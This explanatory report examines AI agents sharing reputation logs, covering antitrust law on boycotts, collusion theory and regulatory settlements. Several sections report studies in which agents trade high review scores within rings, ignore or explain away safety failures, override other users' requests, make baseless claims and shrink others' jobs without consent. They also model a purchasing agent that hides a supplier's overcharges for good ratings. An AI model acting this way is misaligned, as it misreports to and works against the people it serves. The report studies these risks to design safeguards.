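Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops. Outsiders could buy from it at the same prices as members, but members received a share of its profits each year. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific Stationery, which had belonged for 20 years. They gave it no notice, hearing or explanation. An appeals court held that the lack of these safeguards made the expulsion a boycott and illegal per se.

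In 1985 the US Supreme Court reversed that decision. It reasoned that a hearing would not make an illegal boycott lawful, and that the lack of one would not make a lawful expulsion illegal. It then described what the boycotts it had condemned per se generally had in common:

- Firms acted together to put a competitor at a disadvantage, either by refusing to deal with it or by getting its suppliers or customers to refuse.
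- The refusal often cut the competitor off from a supply, facility or market that it needed in order to compete.
- The firms taking part frequently dominated the market.
- They generally had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market more efficient.

A boycott can be illegal per se without having all four features. But a business expelled from a buying cooperative must at least show that the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. Pacific had not tried to show either. It could still buy from Northwest, and in its last year as a member it received about $10,000 in rebates, against sales of $7.6 million. The Court therefore said the expulsion should be judged under the rule of reason.

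The two sides disagreed about why the members had expelled Pacific. Northwest said Pacific had broken a rule requiring members to report changes of ownership, and the Court noted that such a rule could help a cooperative check whether its members were creditworthy. Pacific said the other members were punishing it for also running a wholesale business. The Court said such a motive "might be more troubling", but left it to be judged under the rule of reason too.

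### What European guidance allows

EU guidance gives more weight to whether each firm remains free to choose whom it deals with. The OECD cites the European Commission's guidelines on sustainability agreements, which cover databases of suppliers or distributors with sustainable or unsustainable practices. Under those guidelines, such a database generally does not restrict competition if it neither requires nor forbids its members to deal with the firms it lists.

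The lumber dealers' list would have met that condition, since nobody forbade retailers to buy from a listed wholesaler. Being free to ignore a list of suppliers that sell too cheaply therefore can't be enough by itself to make the list safe. The guidance concerns databases about sustainability, and the Commission assesses other exchanges of sensitive information under its general rules.

In its note to the OECD, the EU says that warnings between online marketplaces about sellers of counterfeits are a benefit that could help justify an exchange of information, because they help each marketplace detect such sellers and protect its own customers. The EU does not say that marketplaces may jointly decide whom to ban.

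### Telling a warning from a boycott

These cases suggest asking what conduct the raters object to, whether they compete with the seller, whether each reader decides for itself what to do, and whether the seller can find out about the rating and contest it.

The reported conduct matters most in telling a warning from a boycott. A warning protects its readers if it describes something that could harm them too, such as fraud or late delivery. The entry about Shop D's discount protects nobody who deals with Shop D, because a shop that swaps stock with it gets the same stock whether Shop D charges $80 or $68 for headphones.

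How far to trust raters depends partly on whether they compete with the seller, which can change from one sale to the next. The timber wholesalers supplied the retailers and competed with them only when they sold to a builder. Pacific also competed with other members of its cooperative, but competition between the parties is not enough to prove an unlawful boycott.

Notice and appeal matter least in American antitrust law. The lumber dealers investigated complaints and the dress guild had two levels of tribunal, but both lost. Northwest offered no procedure, yet avoided per se illegality. A fair procedure still reduces mistakes, because an honest seller can't correct a rating it doesn't know about.

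The requirements for winning an appeal are more revealing. A wholesaler could get off the lumber dealers' list by no longer selling to builders. In a log meant to prevent fraud, a seller would clear its name by showing that it had delivered the goods or by refunding the money. If Shop D can clear its name only by going back to $80, the appeal procedure adds to the pressure on it to charge that price.

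### When four agents run on one model

When agents share a model, it is harder to tell whether each one decides for itself. Suppose a false report accuses an honest wholesaler of short deliveries, and each of four shops' agents has a 20 per cent chance of believing it and dropping the wholesaler. If the agents' mistakes are independent, the chance that all four drop the wholesaler is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. If all four run on the same model and always react alike, the chance is 20 per cent, which is 125 times as high, even though the wholesaler loses 0.8 customers on average in both cases.

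Identical agents are also better at shutting out a real cheat. If each agent has an 80 per cent chance of acting on a true report, four independent agents all refuse the cheat 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), while four identical agents do so 80 per cent of the time. Varied agents therefore make it easier for a cheat to find at least one victim, but also for an honest seller to keep at least one customer.

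Real agents that share a model would fall somewhere in between, because their owners give them different instructions and they have different records of past dealings. No published experiment seems to have measured how often they would drop the same seller after one bad report. The nearest evidence is the identical opening prices in Lee's experiment. The model may also affect how harsh the report is. In Zhu and colleagues' study, agents running on reasoning models mostly criticised a donor they saw refuse to give, while agents running on chat models mostly posted neutral comments.

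Identical reactions are not an agreement, but Eastern States limits that defence. If the shops set up a log so that its readers would shun discounters, they could not easily excuse the result by saying that each agent decided for itself. The defence is much stronger for a shop that joined a log about fraud and didn't know which model its rivals used.

For cases in between, a court can ask whether refusing would be profitable even if nobody else refused. American courts accept conduct as evidence of an agreement if it makes sense only when rivals join in. Shop B's refusal to swap stock with Shop D could be such conduct. Suppose the swaps earn Shop B $300 a month. If Shop B alone stops, it loses that $300, and Shop D swaps with Shops A and C instead and goes on discounting. If all three stop and Shop D returns to its $80 price, Shop B still loses the $300 but wins back customers worth $500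 a month, which leaves it $200 ahead.

The result is different if Shop D cheats. Suppose it cheats on 40 per cent of swaps, and that Shop B earns $20 from each honest swap and loses $60 when Shop D cheats. Shop B then loses an average of $12 a swap (0.6 × $20 − 0.4 × $60), so it should refuse to swap with Shop D, whatever the others do.

A shared model could make this test misleading. An agent that knows its rivals run on the same model may expect them to refuse whenever it does. Shunning Shop D for discounting could then be profitable even if the agents never discussed it, and their refusals would look like the result of an agreement when there was none.

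An investigator could learn more by copying Shop B's agent, telling the copy that Shops A and C will keep dealing with Shop D, and seeing whether it still refuses to. If it does, Shop B probably has its own reason. If it goes back to swapping stock with Shop D, the original refusal depended on what the agent expected its rivals to do. That would undermine any claim that Shop B was only protecting itself, though it would not prove an agreement.

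### Short deliveries and secret discounts

The headphone shops' log contains both kinds of bad rating. One is for a wholesaler that billed for a full order but shipped only half, and the other is for Shop D.

| | The wholesaler | Shop D |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Billing for goods it did not ship | Selling below list price |
| Whom it harms | Possibly the next shop that orders | Only rival sellers |
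| Do the raters compete with it? | No | Yes |
| Does refusing pay if nobody else refuses? | Yes, if it is likely to cheat again | No |
| How it can clear its name | By refunding the shortfall | By returning to $80 |
| Likely legal position | Lawful to warn others if each shop decides for itself | Unlawful if the shops jointly refuse to deal with it because of its prices |

The shops could still break the law by punishing the wholesaler together. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *An agreement intended to exclude a competitor is contrary to the competition rules* summarises a case in which three major Slovak banks jointly closed the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech financial company. The Court ruled that it made no difference whether Akcenta had been operating illegally, because the rules protect competition in the market as well as the individual competitor. The dress guild made a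 similar argument and lost. The wholesaler does not compete with the shops, so these precedents do not fit exactly, but the shops would be safer sharing the evidence without agreeing what to do with it.

Under American law, a marketplace has more freedom to expel a proven cheat. The Supreme Court said in the Northwest case that a cooperative must be able to enforce reasonable rules, and a rule against billing for missing goods would be easy to defend. Courts would look more closely at the expulsion if sellers had nowhere else to sell.

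Shop D has a strong complaint, but it might be unable to prove a boycott that is illegal per se. Stock swaps and referrals are useful but probably not essential, so a court could judge a refusal to provide them under the rule of reason. The shops would be in much greater trouble if they were using the refusal to enforce an agreed price of $80, since that would be price fixing.

The shops would also be at risk if they jointly pressed the manufacturer to stop supplying Shop D. In General Motors (1966), the US Supreme Court condemned as per se illegal a boycott in which Chevrolet dealers in Los Angeles worked with each other and the manufacturer to stop sales through discounters. The law is more lenient if only one shop complains. In Business Electronics v. Sharp (1988), the Court held that a manufacturer's agreement with one dealer to drop a price-cutter is not illegal per se unless it also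 sets a price or price level. A log makes joint pressure harder to distinguish from individual complaints, because the manufacturer's agent could mistake three shops' coordinated entries about Shop D for separate complaints.

The shops could also punish a discount while citing another reason, as Pacific said its cooperative had done. If their agents stop dealing with Shop D after one late delivery, an investigator should check how they treated other shops that delivered late. If Shop A was late three times and kept its stock swaps, lateness is unlikely to be the real reason. This could happen even if no one told the agents to hide anything, because an agent biased against Shop D over its prices might give more weight to its other faults. The investigator would therefore have to compare the agents' decisions as well as their stated reasons.

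### Sellers with no record

A new seller can be shut out without a single bad rating. Buyers have good reason to distrust unknown agents, since a cheat can return under a new name. But if buyers' agents deal only with sellers that already have ratings, a newcomer can't make the sales it needs to earn them.

Suppose a new headphone shop gets 100 enquiries a month, one enquiry in ten would normally lead to a sale, and half of its customers leave a rating. If buyers' agents accept newcomers, the shop makes ten sales a month and collects ten ratings in two months. If 95 per cent of the agents insist on ten ratings first, it makes one sale every two months and needs more than three years to collect ten ratings. If all of them insist, as they might if they ran on the same model, it makes no sales and so never gets a rating.

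A dishonest newcomer can easily get around the history requirement with fake ratings. At the cost Xiong and colleagues found on Base, ten would come to less than three cents, so the requirement mainly keeps out honest sellers.

Without a fixed requirement, a newcomer can make up for its lack of history by charging less. Suppose a buyer values a pair of headphones at $100 and pays in advance, and the newcomer has a 10 per cent chance of taking the money and sending nothing. Buying from an established shop at $80 leaves the buyer $20 better off. Buying from the newcomer at a price p leaves the buyer better off by 0.9 × $100 − p on average, so the buyer does at least as well if p is $70 or less. If the headphones cost the newcomer $60, it can charge $70, earn $10 a pair and build a record.

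This route is closed if discounts lead to bad ratings in the log, because a newcomer with no record has to charge less. The established shops adopted the rule to discipline Shop D, but it would also keep newcomers out, even if the shops never discussed doing that.

A buyer that decides on its own to require a ratings history is normally within its rights, just as a lone lumber retailer could choose its suppliers. That changes if established sellers jointly set the requirement or control who can obtain ratings. The Supreme Court's list of per se boycotts includes Radiant Burners (1961), in which a maker of gas heaters alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests for an industry seal of approval. Without the seal, gas companies would not supply gas for its heaters. If buyers' agents refuse every unrated seller, ratings become as essential as that seal, and sellers who together deny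 them to a newcomer could face a similar claim. A newcomer that cannot read the log can be in the same position, like an insurer without access to a claims pool.

Established sellers can also use a log to find newcomers. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission warns that colluding firms can use an information exchange to learn where and when others are trying to enter the market, and so target them. An entry such as "new seller, offering $70 to first-time buyers" would look like a routine caution about an unknown agent, but established sellers could also learn from it which customers to win back and what price to beat.

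## When agents favour one another over the people they work for

The hotel's purchasing agent does not report missing sheets, and the laundry's agent gives it high ratings. This arrangement costs the hotel money every month, whereas price fixing by selling agents usually benefits their owners. Economists describe the problem with a model they developed for human supervisors.

### Tirole's supervisor

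The economist Jean Tirole published the model in 1986. An earlier, less formal version, Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), has a principal, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes pieces, some faulty, and the principal can see only how many arrive. The supervisor checks a sample and reports how many were faulty.

If the worker and supervisor can't make secret deals, a fixed salary gives the supervisor no reason to lie, and the principal can pay the worker less when the supervisor reports more faults. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, both gain when the supervisor reports fewer faults and they share the worker's extra pay. In this example, the principal then learns nothing from the supervisor and would do better not to hire one. A supervisor is still useful if the principal can see a result that depends on quality, such as customer complaints, and tie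 the supervisor's pay to it.

Tirole expected most secret rewards to be favours, not money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organisations mostly sided with their workers, which made it hard for their superiors to learn what was going on. Tirole also argues that long relationships help people keep such deals. Idowu and colleagues note that regulators often rotate their staff so that inspectors don't grow too close to the firms they inspect.

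In the hotel's case, the purchasing agent is the supervisor, the laundry is the worker, and the favour is a rating.

### When hiding a fault pays

A rating may matter to an AI agent, even though the agent has no obvious use for a bribe. Its owner may have told it to protect its reputation, or its training may have rewarded high ratings. A well-rated agent may also win more customers for the company that supplies it.

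Suppose that silence gets the agent a better rating than reporting the fault would, and that the difference is worth R. The hotel pays a bonus B for each fault the agent reports. If the agent stays silent, there is a chance q that the hotel finds out anyway, which costs the agent L. Hiding the fault then pays when

R > B + qL

Suppose the laundry overcharges the hotel by $200 a month. The better rating is worth $60 a month to the agent's supplier, and the hotel pays no bonus. Each month there is a 5 per cent chance that someone at the hotel counts the sheets and the supplier loses a contract worth $400. Silence therefore costs the supplier an average of $20 a month (0.05 × $400) and brings in $60, so an agent that serves its supplier's interests stays silent.

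The hotel could change this by counting the sheets more often. The agent no longer gains by staying silent once the chance of a count exceeds 15 per cent, or about one month in seven. A bonus of more than $40 for each reported fault would also work, although it would tempt the agent to invent faults.

Ratings are a cheaper favour than cash. A $60 bribe would leave the laundry with $140 of its $200, but a good rating costs it almost nothing, even if it adds fake ones like those Xiong and colleagues found. The advantage of cash is that the laundry can offer more of it. If the laundry were willing to pay up to $200, a $40 bonus would no longer keep the agent honest.

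The laundry can raise R by promising praise or by threatening a bad rating. If every supplier praises every purchasing agent, readers stop trusting the praise and it loses its value. But as praise becomes more common, a single bad rating stands out more, so the threat gets stronger.

The purchasing agent might also stop counting the sheets. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes a reward for not monitoring at all. In an AI agent, this would be harder to catch than hiding a fault. An auditor could find a hidden fault by comparing the agent's report with its records, but if the agent never counted, there would be no fault in the records to find.

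### Retaliation on eBay

The best evidence that people distort ratings in this way comes from online markets. Until spring 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other as positive, neutral or negative. Each rating appeared immediately, so whoever rated second could respond to the first rating. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) analysed about 700,000 transactions from seven countries.

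About 70 per cent of traders left a rating. Both sides left one in 64 per cent of transactions, compared with the 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7) expected if they had decided independently. Sellers left a rating 87 per cent of the time when the buyer already had, and 51 per cent when the buyer had not.

The order in which buyers and sellers rated each other also affected their ratings. The correlation between the two ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.88 when the seller went second and 0.35 when the buyer did. When both sides left a rating that was neutral, negative or later withdrawn, the seller had gone second in more than 85 per cent of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day. Some buyers seem to have protected themselves by waiting. Among those who criticised a seller and still received a positive rating, more than 70 per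 cent had let the seller go first.

As a result, nearly everyone had good ratings. Two thirds of the users Bolton and colleagues examined had no negative ratings. They cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21 per cent of transactions, far more than the ratings suggested. But reciprocity was also useful, because sellers persuaded satisfied buyers to leave a good rating by promising one in return.

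In May 2005 RentACoder, a marketplace for programming work, began hiding each rating until both sides had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed. This reduced the correlation between the two sides' ratings from an average of 0.62 to 0.21. However, average ratings did not change significantly and programmers received fewer ratings, so the ratings did not necessarily become more truthful. On eBay's Brazilian site, which also hid ratings at first, buyers gave a rating that was not positive in 19 per cent of transactions, compared with 1.4 per cent in the United States. Differences between the two countries' postal and payment services might explain part of that gap.

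Bolton and colleagues ran laboratory markets and concluded that changing how feedback flows can produce more accurate ratings, more trust and more efficient trade. In 2007 eBay let buyers add detailed ratings of sellers without sellers being able to retaliate.

An eBay buyer who stayed silent had spent his own money and knew what had gone wrong, so his silence mainly hurt later buyers. The hotel's agent is spending the hotel's money, so its silence hurts the hotel first. Hiding ratings would also help the hotel less, because if the agent reports the missing sheets, the hotel will dispute the bill and the laundry will know who reported them without seeing any rating. To prevent this, the laundry would have to rate the agent before the hotel checked the bill.

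### AI reviewers who trade high scores

The closest AI evidence comes from a simulated research conference where AI agents review one another's papers. The conference relies on its reviewers much as the hotel relies on its purchasing agent. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 50 language-model agents write and review papers for ten rounds. They put ten of the agents into two rings of five and gave each ring the goal of getting as many of its members' papers accepted as possible. A reviewer could score a paper honestly, give an ally the top score or mark down a rival.

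Ring members running on a DeepSeek model gave their allies the top score in 88 to 100 per cent of cases, and those running on a Qwen model in 83 to 100 per cent. They also marked down outsiders. When every author had the same limit on submissions, DeepSeek ring members did this in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent for other DeepSeek reviewers.

Li and colleagues then told ring members to care only about their own papers, which removed most of the reason to treat outsiders more harshly than other reviewers did. The DeepSeek members still marked outsiders down in 39 per cent of cases. Simple programmed agents with the same goal showed no such effect, so belonging to a group seems to influence language models beyond any benefit they get from membership. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) gives less direct support for this. It had 12 AI agents grade one another's answers, and showing whose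 answer it was measurably affected the scores.

The conference experiment shows that agents will trade ratings at the expense of an institution that depends on them, but the prompts offered the top score for allies as an option, so it doesn't show that agents would come up with the idea themselves. Also, no reviewer worked for a person who had asked it to be honest. Agents that could choose their own allies accepted only 20 per cent of proposed pacts, but kept 69 to 93 per cent of those they made.

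### Silence without a favour

Agents may also ignore problems without being rewarded for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating even 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445.

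The teams gave up far more safety to save money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out why. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they had noticed. Some agents passed the problem to another agent or explained it away. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once testing, noticing and fixing were taken into account. In a second task, recommending news articles, however, these behaviours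 consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

None of this involved reputation, since the agents did not rate one another. They shared a goal and, in the basic version, could not exchange messages. They mostly stuck to their assigned part of the job. So before suspecting that a purchasing agent ignored missing sheets because of a deal with the laundry, an investigator should ask whether anyone had told it to check deliveries. An agent already inclined to leave other agents' mistakes alone might also need only a small favour to keep quiet about them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

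In that experiment all the agents worked for the same side. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everybody. In one set of tests, 4 to 16 people ordered food, reserved a restaurant or booked a trip together, and one of them made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

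Depending on the model, at least one of the separate agents overrode another person's request in 65 to 77 per cent of runs. In more than half the runs with Claude models, an agent made a claim about someone that it had no basis for. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that either behaviour caused the poor results, but they did find a more ordinary cause. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in view at checkout in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. When they reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured 73 per cent of the requests, compared with 46 per cent in a rerun without the block.

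These agents harmed other people more clearly than they harmed their own principals. An agent that cancels a stranger's side dish may be serving its own user well. In another test, agents working for different researchers shared a computing budget, and GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group, so a good group result doesn't mean each person's agent was loyal or everyone was treated fairly.

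The agents had no system for reporting past conduct, so the study can't show whether reputation would make them more considerate or more willing to trade favours. Reputation could plausibly do both. An agent that expected a bad rating for deleting someone's side dish might leave it alone, but it might also give in too easily when its own user's wishes conflicted with another agent's.

### Agents that warn about clients

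Agents could also rate the people and firms behind other agents. If a hotel never pays for repairs, a repair firm's agent has good reason to warn others, even though the hotel would prefer silence. Human workers do the same on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks where an employer can reject finished work and pay nothing for it. Workers rate employers on a site called Turkopticon, where other workers can look up the ratings.

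Workers complain about employers who reject good work and about employers who pay little. A worker can see the price of a task before accepting it, but cannot see whether the employer will reject the result. This suggests that when one agent warns another about a client, we should ask whether the second agent could have learned the same thing from the client's offer. If it could, it doesn't need the warning to protect itself, and the warning mainly marks the client as someone to avoid.

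| Report about a client | Can the next agent see it in the offer? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Did not pay for finished work" | No | Protects |
| "The job took three times as long as described" | No | Protects |
| "Demanded a discount after delivery" | No | Protects, if the price was already agreed |
| "Offers $70 for headphones listed at $80" | Yes | Punishes bargaining |
| "Always asks four sellers for a price" | Often not | Punishes bargaining |

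The last row shows that the question isn't enough on its own. A client may compare prices without the seller knowing, but that breaks no promise. As with warnings about sellers, the reported conduct must be something that could hurt the next agent too, which here means a broken promise or a false statement. A client who negotiates for three weeks and then buys nothing is a harder case, since he wastes sellers' time without cheating anyone. Here too, a factual note about the three weeks is fairer than "avoid this client".

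Ratings can harm a client by changing how its own agent behaves. Suppose an office's buying agent saves $10 on each of 20 pairs of headphones a year by asking for a better price. If sellers' agents give low ratings to buyers that bargain, the agent may stop bargaining to protect its reputation. The office then pays $200 more a year and sees only that sellers rate its agent highly.

Human employees have legal protection that AI agents lack. In the US, employees have a right to discuss their pay and press for more together, and antitrust law largely exempts their unions. Independent businesses have no such exemption. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that self-employed lawyers in Washington, D.C. violated antitrust law by jointly refusing new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. AI agents are not employees, so if they jointly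 refused to work for a client who bargained hard, their owners would be in much the same legal position as those lawyers.

An agent that reports on its own principal is harder to judge. Suppose Shop B's agent discovers that the shop sells used headphones as new. Telling a buyer would prevent a fraud, but telling rival shops that Shop B would accept $65 would betray the shop and protect nobody. American agency law generally lets a human agent reveal a client's secrets to protect a more important interest, for example by reporting a crime to the authorities. Under the same principle, telling the buyer or an authority would be better than posting in a log that every rival reads. Agents also make things up, as the food orders showed, so a false accusation could ruin an honest shop.

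### Why competition law reaches little of this

In *Copperweld* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under section 1 of the Sherman Act, because they have the same economic interests. Courts generally treat a firm and its employees the same way. EU law similarly treats companies under common control as a single undertaking. If the hotel's purchasing agent hides a mistake by the hotel's bookkeeping agent, competition law therefore treats them as one business acting alone.

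A lawyer could object that agents working against the hotel don't share its interests. Some American courts make an exception for employees with a personal stake in a conspiracy. It is unclear whether software could have such a stake, but the outside company that supplies the software could, for example if good ratings bring it customers.

The hotel's complaint is about disloyalty and fraud. The hotel and the laundry are separate businesses, so they could make an unlawful agreement, but billing one hotel for missing sheets does not weaken competition between laundries. Competition law would matter if the purchasing agent also showed rival laundries each other's bids and they used these to take turns winning the contract.

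Customers can also lose out through their agents without any agreement to collude. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform and six sellers that learned by trial and error to exploit an AI shopping agent's biases, such as its preference for products at the top of a list. Shoppers' gains, measured as quality minus price, fell by 37 per cent, although the platform and the sellers never communicated. When only the sellers learned, shoppers did slightly better than before. The shopping agent was a formula based on measurements of real models, so the percentages are only illustrative. Affonso argues that antitrust law would miss this harm because it targets coordination.

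### What agency, contract and consumer law offer

A human purchasing manager owes her employer loyalty, so she must pass on information it needs and may not take secret benefits from suppliers. If she takes a bribe, her employer can usually claim the money and may be able to cancel the supplier's contract. These duties fall on people and companies, not on software, so the hotel would have to argue that the company supplying its purchasing agent had agreed to act on the hotel's behalf. The company might reply that it had only licensed a tool.

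Agency law could even hurt the hotel, because courts usually assume that a principal knows what its agent knows. The laundry might argue that the hotel knew about the missing sheets when it accepted the bills. For human agents, the law makes an exception when the agent was acting against the principal, and a supplier that took part in the deception can't normally benefit from the rule. If courts applied the rule to software, they would need to apply the exception too.

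The hotel's simplest claim is against the laundry under their contract, because the hotel paid for sheets that never arrived. It doesn't have to prove that the agents traded favours or explain why its own agent kept quiet. A claim against the agent's supplier depends more on the wording of the contract. The hotel can argue that the supplier broke the contract if it promised that the agent would compare every bill with the delivery record, but may recover little if the supplier promised only access to the software.

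Consumers have more protection than businesses. EU law prohibits traders from misleading consumers, including by leaving out important information, and bans fake consumer reviews. In the United States, an FTC rule in force since October 2024 prohibits businesses from paying for consumer reviews on condition that they are positive. If a shopping assistant hid a cheaper offer in return for a favour from a seller, a consumer authority might be able to act without proving a conspiracy. But the hotel is not a consumer, and a rating one company's agent gives another's is probably not a consumer review.

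These claims all depend on the hotel finding out. With a 5 per cent chance of a count each month, discovery takes 20 months on average, and by then the hotel has overpaid $4,000. To recover the money, the hotel will need delivery records that its purchasing agent may never have made.

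## Safeguards and remedies for agent reputation channels

Victims of a hidden overcharge or boycott may find out too late to recover much. It is better to design a reputation channel to carry less harmful information and to leave a record when something goes wrong. Two recent American settlements show how detailed such rules can be. One is with RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, and the other is with Agri Stats, which compiles reports for meat processors. Both companies passed information between competitors, though neither ran a reputation channel. WilmerHale notes that the authorities have rarely sued over the exchange of information itself, so there are few other models.

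### Live use and training

The government's complaint, printed in the Federal Register's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), alleges that competing landlords let RealPage collect data on their rents, discounts and vacancies every night. It also alleges that RealPage's software used these data to recommend rents to the landlords' rivals, and that the company monitored whether landlords followed the recommendations.

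The settlement distinguishes between training a model and using it live. RealPage trains its models on past data, for example to predict whether tenants will renew their leases. In live use, which the settlement calls "runtime operation", the software recommends today's rent for a particular flat. Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage may train on competing landlords' non-public data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a current lease. It may not use such data live, however old they are, except in a few cases where a building has too little history of its own.

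A model trained on old leases learns how tenants tend to respond to higher rents, while software that looks up a neighbouring landlord's rent shows what that competitor is charging. RealPage's models are also not allowed to learn about differences between areas smaller than a state, which limits what they can learn about a landlord's local rivals.

Agents read a reputation log while they work, which is live use. If the headphone shops had to follow RealPage's terms, their pricing agents could not consult an entry about Shop D's private discount even two years later. The 12-month rule would help only a supplier that trained a pricing model on old entries.

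The settlement also limits the software's features. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting a recommended rent or make it harder to reject one. The software may accept recommendations automatically only within limits each landlord has set. Any daily cap on changes to a recommended rent must be the same for increases and decreases. Software that let rents rise by 5 per cent a day but fall by only 1 per cent would tend to push them up.

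A monitor chosen by the department and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, or up to four and a half if the department extends the term. The monitor can inspect the software's code and documents showing how RealPage trains its models.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). WSOC-TV reported that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing and that North Carolina's own case was ongoing.

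The terms are stricter for a landlord that builds its own software. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a property company, would bar the company's own software from training on other companies' non-public data of any age. It would also bar Willow Bridge from agreeing with other landlords to use a particular pricing product. That second rule would complicate a shared log, which works only if competitors agree to use it, so the log would have to stay clearly separate from pricing.

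### What Agri Stats may still report

Meat processors sent Agri Stats data directly from their accounting systems. According to the complaint in *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc.; Proposed Final Judgment* (Federal Register, 2026), a processor had to supply complete data on every plant to receive the reports. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to the restaurants and grocers that bought the meat. One employee told a restaurant group that it would not be "prudent" to let non-users see them.

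The settlement bans Agri Stats' sales reports, which compared each processor's prices with its competitors'. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that other reports may continue, but most can no longer show figures for a single company or plant, and none may list or rank the participants. Anyone can buy most of the reports without contributing data, and Agri Stats can't charge buyers outside the industry more than small processors pay on average.

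| | RealPage | Agri Stats |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors' prices | No live use, with a narrow exception | No sales reports, but a subsidiary may sell broad price averages |
| Minimum age of data | 12 months, for training only | 45 days on average, and 90 days for production decisions |
| Averages | Landlords may not see rivals' non-public data even as averages | At least three processors in major figures, none supplying over 70 per cent of the data |
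| Access for the other side of the market | Not required | Most reports on sale to anyone |
| Monitor | Three years, with a possible extension | Seven years |
| Status in December 2026 | Approved in May | Interim order in force since May, final approval apparently pending |

The interim order requires Agri Stats to follow the terms while the court decides whether to approve them. The 60-day public comment period began on 5 June, but no report of a final decision seems to have appeared by early December.

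The numerical limits are looser than those of the old American safety zone, which required data more than three months old from at least five contributors, with none supplying more than 25 per cent. An average can reveal a lot about a firm that supplies 70 per cent of it. Suppose three processors have a weighted average cost of $1.00 a pound, and the two smaller ones each have a weight of 15 per cent. One of the small processors has a cost of $1.10 and guesses that the other's is between $0.90 and $1.10. If it knows the weights, it can work out that the large processor's cost is between about $0.96 and $1.00.

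Other competitors therefore shouldn't treat the settlement as a new safe harbour. Agri Stats accepted these limits along with wider access, seven years of supervision and a ban on sales reports. A log that copied only the numerical limits would have much weaker protection.

### A lawyer at the meeting

Trade associations have long had to let competitors meet without helping them collude. They typically circulate an agenda in advance, keep minutes, and have a lawyer present to stop any discussion of prices. An outside firm often collects statistics so that members don't see one another's figures.

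RealPage's settlement requires some of these precautions. A person trained in antitrust law must monitor meetings where landlords discuss the pricing software. If anyone raises pricing strategies or trends based on non-public data, RealPage's compliance officer must tell the government within 30 days who took part and hand over any chats or documents. *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026) reports that Agri Stats agreed to written antitrust policies, annual staff training and outside legal oversight to settle a separate lawsuit by consumers who bought chicken.

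Such precautions are evidence of what a group meant to do, but they don't make a harmful exchange lawful. In Chicago Board of Trade (1918), the US Supreme Court said that good intentions will not save an otherwise objectionable rule, though knowing the intention may help a court interpret the facts. Precautions can also count against a firm. If a lawyer warns the headphone shops about the entry on Shop D and they leave it up, they can no longer say they didn't know.

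A lawyer can't attend a conversation between agents in the same way. If four agents each post 500 messages a day and a lawyer needs 30 seconds per message, a day's messages take almost 17 hours to read. The shops would need software to hold back suspicious messages and a lawyer to check those and a random sample of the rest. They should keep the blocked messages, because a series of attempts to post discounts would show that an agent needs new instructions.

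### A standard form for reports

The headphone shops could replace their free-text log with a standard form. The table lists seven design choices and what traders who rely on the log to judge strangers would lose with each. Nobody appears to have tested all seven together on a channel used by agents.

| Design choice | Harm it reduces | Cost to trust between strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields, with none for prices or bargaining | Exposed discounts, customer profiling | Agents can't describe a new kind of fraud |
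| Proof of a transaction | Fake ratings, hearsay about rivals | Nobody can report a fraud they avoided |
| Delay | Quick punishment of price cuts | A cheat finds more victims before the warning appears |
| Equal access for buyers | Sellers knowing more than customers | Fear of retaliation may discourage reports |
| No joint recommendations | Boycotts | Each agent must judge the evidence itself |
| Right of reply | False accusations | Cheats can cast doubt on true reports |
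| Kept logs | Hidden collusion, lost evidence | Members may share less for fear of leaks |

The form could record who failed to do what, with a short menu of faults such as non-delivery, missing goods and non-payment. It should not record amounts of money, because a report that Shop D owes a customer a $68 refund reveals to every rival what Shop D charged. It can instead record what share of the order is missing. It also needs no field for how a customer bargains.

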